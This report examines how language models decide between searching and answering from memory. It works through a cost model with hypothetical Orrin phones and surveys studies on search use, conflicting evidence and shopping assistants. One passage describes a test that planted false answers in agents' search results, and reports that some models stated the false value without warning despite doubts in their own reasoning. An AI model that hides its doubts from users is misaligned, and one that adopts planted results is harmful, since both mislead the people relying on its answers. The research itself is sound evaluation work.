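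The set of questions a model can answer from memory also changes during training. *SAAS* (2026) therefore has the current version of the model attempt questions with and without search, and compares the results to set the boundary between answering from memory and searching. A phone whose specifications the model recalls only some of the time would fall close to that boundary. If 5 of 8 attempts from memory gave the Orrin 8's correct capacity and all 8 attempts with search did, whether the model was trained to search would depend on whether the method counted 5 out of 8 as good enough. A learned policy also has to work for products that did not exist during training, and none of these papers tests that.

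### When a search is worth its cost

The threshold for answering can be extended to cover searching. As before, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns 0. Let p be the probability that the model is right from memory, q the probability that it is right after a search, and c the cost of the search in points. The model should search when

max(0, q − k(1 − q)) − c > max(0, p − k(1 − p))

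Each maximum is there because the model can decline to answer. If the model would answer whether or not it searched, the rule simplifies to (1 + k)(q − p) > c. The gain from searching therefore grows with the improvement in accuracy and with the penalty for mistakes.

The table uses k = 1 and c = 0.1. All the probabilities are assumptions.

| Question | Right from memory (p) | Right after a search (q) | Best score without searching | Score with a search, less its cost | Search? |
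|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin 7, battery | 95% | 97% | 0.90 | 0.84 | no |
| Orrin 8, battery | 60% | 93% | 0.20 | 0.76 | yes |
| Orrin 9, battery | 25% | 90% | 0 (declining) | 0.70 | yes |
| Orrin 7, price today | 52% | 85% | 0.04 | 0.60 | yes |

The last row shows why a model needs to look up a price even when the product is well known. Suppose the model is 98% sure that the Orrin 7 cost $799 at the training cutoff, and the price has a 10% chance of changing each month. Six months later, the probability that $799 is still right is 0.98 × 0.9⁶, or about 52%.

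If a model looks up prices only when its confidence is low, it will not catch an outdated one. It may still give "$799" a probability of 98%, because that is the figure in its training data, and nothing in the digits shows that the price is six months old. *FreshQA* would call prices fast-changing facts, so always looking them up is safer than relying on the model's confidence.

Overconfidence also leads a model to skip the searches for specifications that would help it most. Suppose a model has copied 4,850 mAh from the Orrin 8 and is 95% sure that the Orrin 9 has the same capacity. It estimates that it will score 0.90 points on average by answering from memory and 0.70 by searching, so it answers from memory. If such answers are right only 25% of the time, it scores −0.50 on average, 1.2 points less than if it had searched. The same confidence about the Orrin 7 does no harm.

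The cost of a real search can be estimated in tokens. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, base the following formula on typical commercial prices:

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

Reading a 40-token question and writing a 50-token answer costs a model 60. If it also runs one search that returns 2,000 tokens of text, the cost rises to 50 + 510 + 500 = 1,060, nearly 18 times as much. This gives a company with millions of users a strong reason to avoid needless searches.

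Xie and colleagues divide total tokens by the number of correct responses and call the result tokens per correctness. This measure is useful for comparing systems but would be a poor rule for deciding whether to search, because it doesn't account for the harm of wrong answers. For the Orrin 8, guessing would use 60/0.6 = 100 tokens per correct answer, against about 1,140 with a search, so guessing would score far better despite being wrong 40% of the time.

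### Searching too little and too much

Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested when commercial products run a search. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about facts from news of November 17 and 18, 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Another 200 questions covered common knowledge. Each model could call its own developer's search tool.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and for only 2 of the 200 common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. It did not search for the other 152, and on 90 of them it chose the option "not enough information", although a search could have supplied the answer.

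Because of an error in the test code, GPT-5 mini never received the rule limiting its searches, while Mistral Small and Grok 4 Fast did. Grok 4 Fast still searched readily, so the rule alone doesn't explain Mistral Small's behaviour. The models are all from 2025, and the researchers ran each question only once.

The wording of the questions also mattered. About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". The main score adds a point when a model searches and answers correctly, usually subtracts one when it does not search, and averages the results. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 on news questions with a time cue but only 0.57–0.58 on those without one. The question "What is the battery capacity of the Orrin 8?" has no time cue, so even models that usually search when they should might answer it from memory.

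Searching too much causes different errors. Xie and colleagues gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer, and let them search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. Searching raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But it also lowered the share of unanswerable questions that models declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%, and doubled the cost per correct response.

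Correct refusals fell from 69.6% to 60.7% on the unanswerable questions that had false premises, such as how many eggs tigers lay. A question about the invented Orrin 8 Lite also has a false premise, and a search for it would return plenty of pages about the real Orrin 8. Models declined more often when the results contained direct evidence that a question had no answer. Search results are unlikely to contain such evidence for an invented phone, because people rarely publish pages saying that a phone does not exist.

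Most of the benefit came from the first few searches. When the researchers allowed OpenAI's o4-mini up to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its ability to decline kept getting worse. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high improved accuracy by only half a percentage point and nearly tripled the cost per correct response.

### When the page has the wrong figure

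A search can return a figure that is wrong for the question. Suppose the maker of the Orrin 9 sells a version with a larger battery in China. A model that searches for the Orrin 9's battery capacity in January 2026 might find the Chinese version's figure when the user is asking about a version sold elsewhere.

| Page in the results | Figure | Problem | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop listing for the Chinese version | 5,500 mAh | Wrong region | Market or model number |
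| Buying guide from before the launch | 4,850 mAh | Outdated, describes the Orrin 8 | Date and product name |
| Leak from August 2025 | 5,000 mAh | Rumour | Date, or words such as "expected" |
| Maker's specification page | 5,200 mAh | None | |

All three wrong figures are dangerous because they are plausible for a phone. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran an early test of how models handle such errors. They took 1,294 questions, each with a text that contained the answer, and altered the answers in the texts. For drug doses, sports records and figures in the news, they multiplied the correct number by factors from 0.1 to 10.

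When GPT-4o could answer correctly from memory but was given a text with a wrong answer, it gave the wrong answer 60.8% of the time. An early version of Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. The further the text's figure was from the truth, the less often models used it. In one example, the correct maximum dose of a drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It kept that answer when the text gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but changed it to 45 mg when the text gave 45 mg.

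The smallest changes to these numbers were 20% up or down. The Orrin 8's 4,850 mAh is only 6.7% below the Orrin 9's true capacity, so a model would probably be even more likely to accept it.

Newer models also accept false answers when they run the searches themselves. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a search tool and 418 questions from an April 2026 version of *FreshQA*, and secretly rewrote the answers in the search results. Models used the false answer 68.0% of the time if it had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one. They used made-up names and implausible numbers or dates 36.9% of the time, and unrelated answers 12.6% of the time. An outdated price or a predecessor's battery capacity would count as a once-correct or easily confused answer.

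Models also adopted the false, confusable value an average of 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, did so 33–40% of the time on a smaller set of questions. Models did this most often for fast-changing facts, where relying on a search over memory makes the most sense.

In some cases the model's reasoning included doubts about the result and the correct value, but the final answer still gave the false value with no warning. Instructions to verify results reduced these errors and had little effect on accuracy when the results were correct. Labelling a result as unreliable also helped somewhat.

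These rates overstate how often an ordinary search would mislead a model, because the researchers planted the errors. Real results usually include several pages, some of them right. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the original text, GPT-4o adopted false answers in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%, and used correct text in 86.8%, down from 90.3%. For a new phone, though, several pages may repeat the same incorrect leak, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

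Searching can also make a model overconfident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) contrasts web search with code execution. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search usually returns pages whether or not they answer the question. The paper argues that models then treat having searched as evidence that their answer is careful. A model that has read the listing for the Chinese Orrin 9 may therefore state 5,500 mAh more confidently than it would state a guess.

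### When memory overrides the page

Models can also ignore a correct page, though this was rare in Wu and colleagues' test. When the text was right and the model's memory was wrong, GPT-4o kept its own answer 4.1% of the time, and no model did so more than 7.4% of the time. In a more extreme case, Gemini 3 rejected real search results.

Results from other experiments vary on how often models rely on memory over the text they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of these experiments. In one, models read passages with swapped names and kept their own answers 47% of the time. In the other, models read fluent passages supporting a false answer and followed the text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. It also cites a study in which models relied on memory less than 3.6% of the time when given 50 to 100 passages.

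Recent models still have trouble with such conflicts. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it was supposed to answer from a text fell by about 31 percentage points when the text contradicted what the model had learned. Models relied more on memory when the text was less plausible. That is sensible if the text is wrong, but it could cause errors when a new product differs sharply from its predecessor. If the Orrin 9 really had a 7,500 mAh battery, a model whose training suggested about 5,000 might fail to use the figure on the maker's page.

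A model is also less likely to follow the text it finds when it is more confident in its own answer. In *ClashEval*, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the remembered answer made the model 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the text, depending on the subject. A model that knows little about the Orrin 9 would therefore be more likely to accept the correct page, but also more likely to accept a leak. If a model is confident in a figure it has copied from the Orrin 8, that figure could prevent a search, or compete with the result if the model searches anyway.

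Wu and colleagues used these probabilities to settle conflicts. They had the model answer with and without the text, ranked each answer's probability among those of other answers given under the same condition, and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its own answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5% by their main measure. The method seems better suited to the Orrin 7, whose figures the model recalls reliably, than to a phone for which the model's confidence may come from training data about a predecessor.

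### Shopping assistants

Shopping assistants search more readily than ordinary chatbots, and some receive data straight from shops. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that merchants can send ChatGPT their product listings and promotions, as retailers including Target and Best Buy already do. A direct feed should help with prices, which change too often for old web pages to be reliable. OpenAI gives no error rate for the prices or specifications that reach users this way.

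A model with access to current information may still recommend older products. In late 2025, a journalist for The Verge asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot for a good smartwatch to use with a particular Android phone, and described the results in *My AI shopping assistants are stuck in the past*. Gemini's three top picks were mostly watches from 2022 and 2023, though it also mentioned some of the latest models. The article does not report the same pattern for the other three assistants.

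ChatGPT's top suggestion was the Garmin Vivoactive 5, although the Vivoactive 6 was already out. Perplexity suggested the latest Pixel Watch but also a Samsung watch from 2021. Copilot recommended the CMF Watch Pro 2 rather than the newer Pro 3. When the journalist asked for the best "current" watches, all four chatbots included the Pro 3 but still listed older models beside it.

The article suggests that newer watches may have been missing because they had fewer reviews. If so, the shortage of text about a new product limits what a model finds by searching as well as what it learns in training. The older watches were still on sale, so recommending them was not a factual error. One journalist's questions can't show how often this happens, but the effect of the word "current" fits Pathirage and Srijomkwan's finding about time cues.

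In that test, ChatGPT used shopping research, a feature that asks about the buyer's needs, searches for several minutes and writes a guide. It runs on a version of GPT-5 mini trained with reinforcement learning for shopping tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI recommends an ordinary ChatGPT response for checking a price or confirming a feature, so someone who only wants the Orrin 8's battery capacity would not normally use shopping research.

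OpenAI measured the feature's "product accuracy", the percentage of recommended products that meet the buyer's requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a shopping agent that researches and compares products* reports 64% for shopping research, 56% for GPT-5-Thinking, 52% for GPT-5-Thinking-mini and 37% for ChatGPT Search. Search Engine Journal gives 52% for shopping research, probably by confusing it with GPT-5-Thinking-mini, the model it was built on.

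These percentages measure how often the recommended products met the shopper's requirements, not how many of the listed specifications were correct. If someone asks for a gaming laptop under $1,000 with a screen larger than 15 inches, a laptop that meets those requirements counts as a success even if the guide misstates its battery capacity. OpenAI warns that shopping research can get details such as price and availability wrong, and advises buyers to check the merchant's site.

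*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested similar requests on the open web. Its 145 tasks, which 35 experts helped to write and check, come with lists of real products that meet every requirement. Without search tools, models had to rely on memory and found only 1–3% of the listed products.

With search, GPT-5.2 found 26.0% of the listed products, but only 13.5% of its recommendations were on the list. The benchmark combines the two percentages into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which was 17.8% for GPT-5.2. The tasks are demanding even for human experts, who scored 30.0%. The experts found slightly fewer of the listed products than GPT-5.2 did, but 38.5% of their recommendations were on the list.

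A separate measure comes closer to checking specifications by counting how often the reasons given for a recommendation are factually correct and logically sound. GPT-5.2 scored 91.7% and the experts 91.0%. ChatGPT's deep research feature, which reads many more pages, had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.2 (22.5%) but gave valid reasons only 83.1% of the time. Reading more pages helped it find suitable products but did not make its statements about them more reliable.

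*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did not involve searching, which makes it easier to see how models use the information they have. Ten models received 169 shopping conversations and a fixed set of 1,603 product records. Some records lacked a price or specifications, and a good reply had to treat those details as unknown. The researchers scored basic requirements separately from the extra help an excellent adviser would give. GPT-6.1 Sol met 95.9% of the basic criteria but only 29.6% of the criteria for extra help, while Claude Opus 5 met 89.0% and 39.8%.

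Product claims that the records did not support were the largest group of basic failures, at 30.8%. This is the same error as inventing a battery capacity for the Orrin 9, except that the model had a record available. Another 10.0% involved evidence that did not match the product, as when a reply about the Orrin 9 cites the Orrin 8's 4,850 mAh. Unsupported facts about the purchase itself, presumably including prices, made up 5.5%. The three open-weight Qwen3.5 models failed basic criteria far more often than the rest and probably produced over half of the failures, so the strongest models may make these errors in different proportions.
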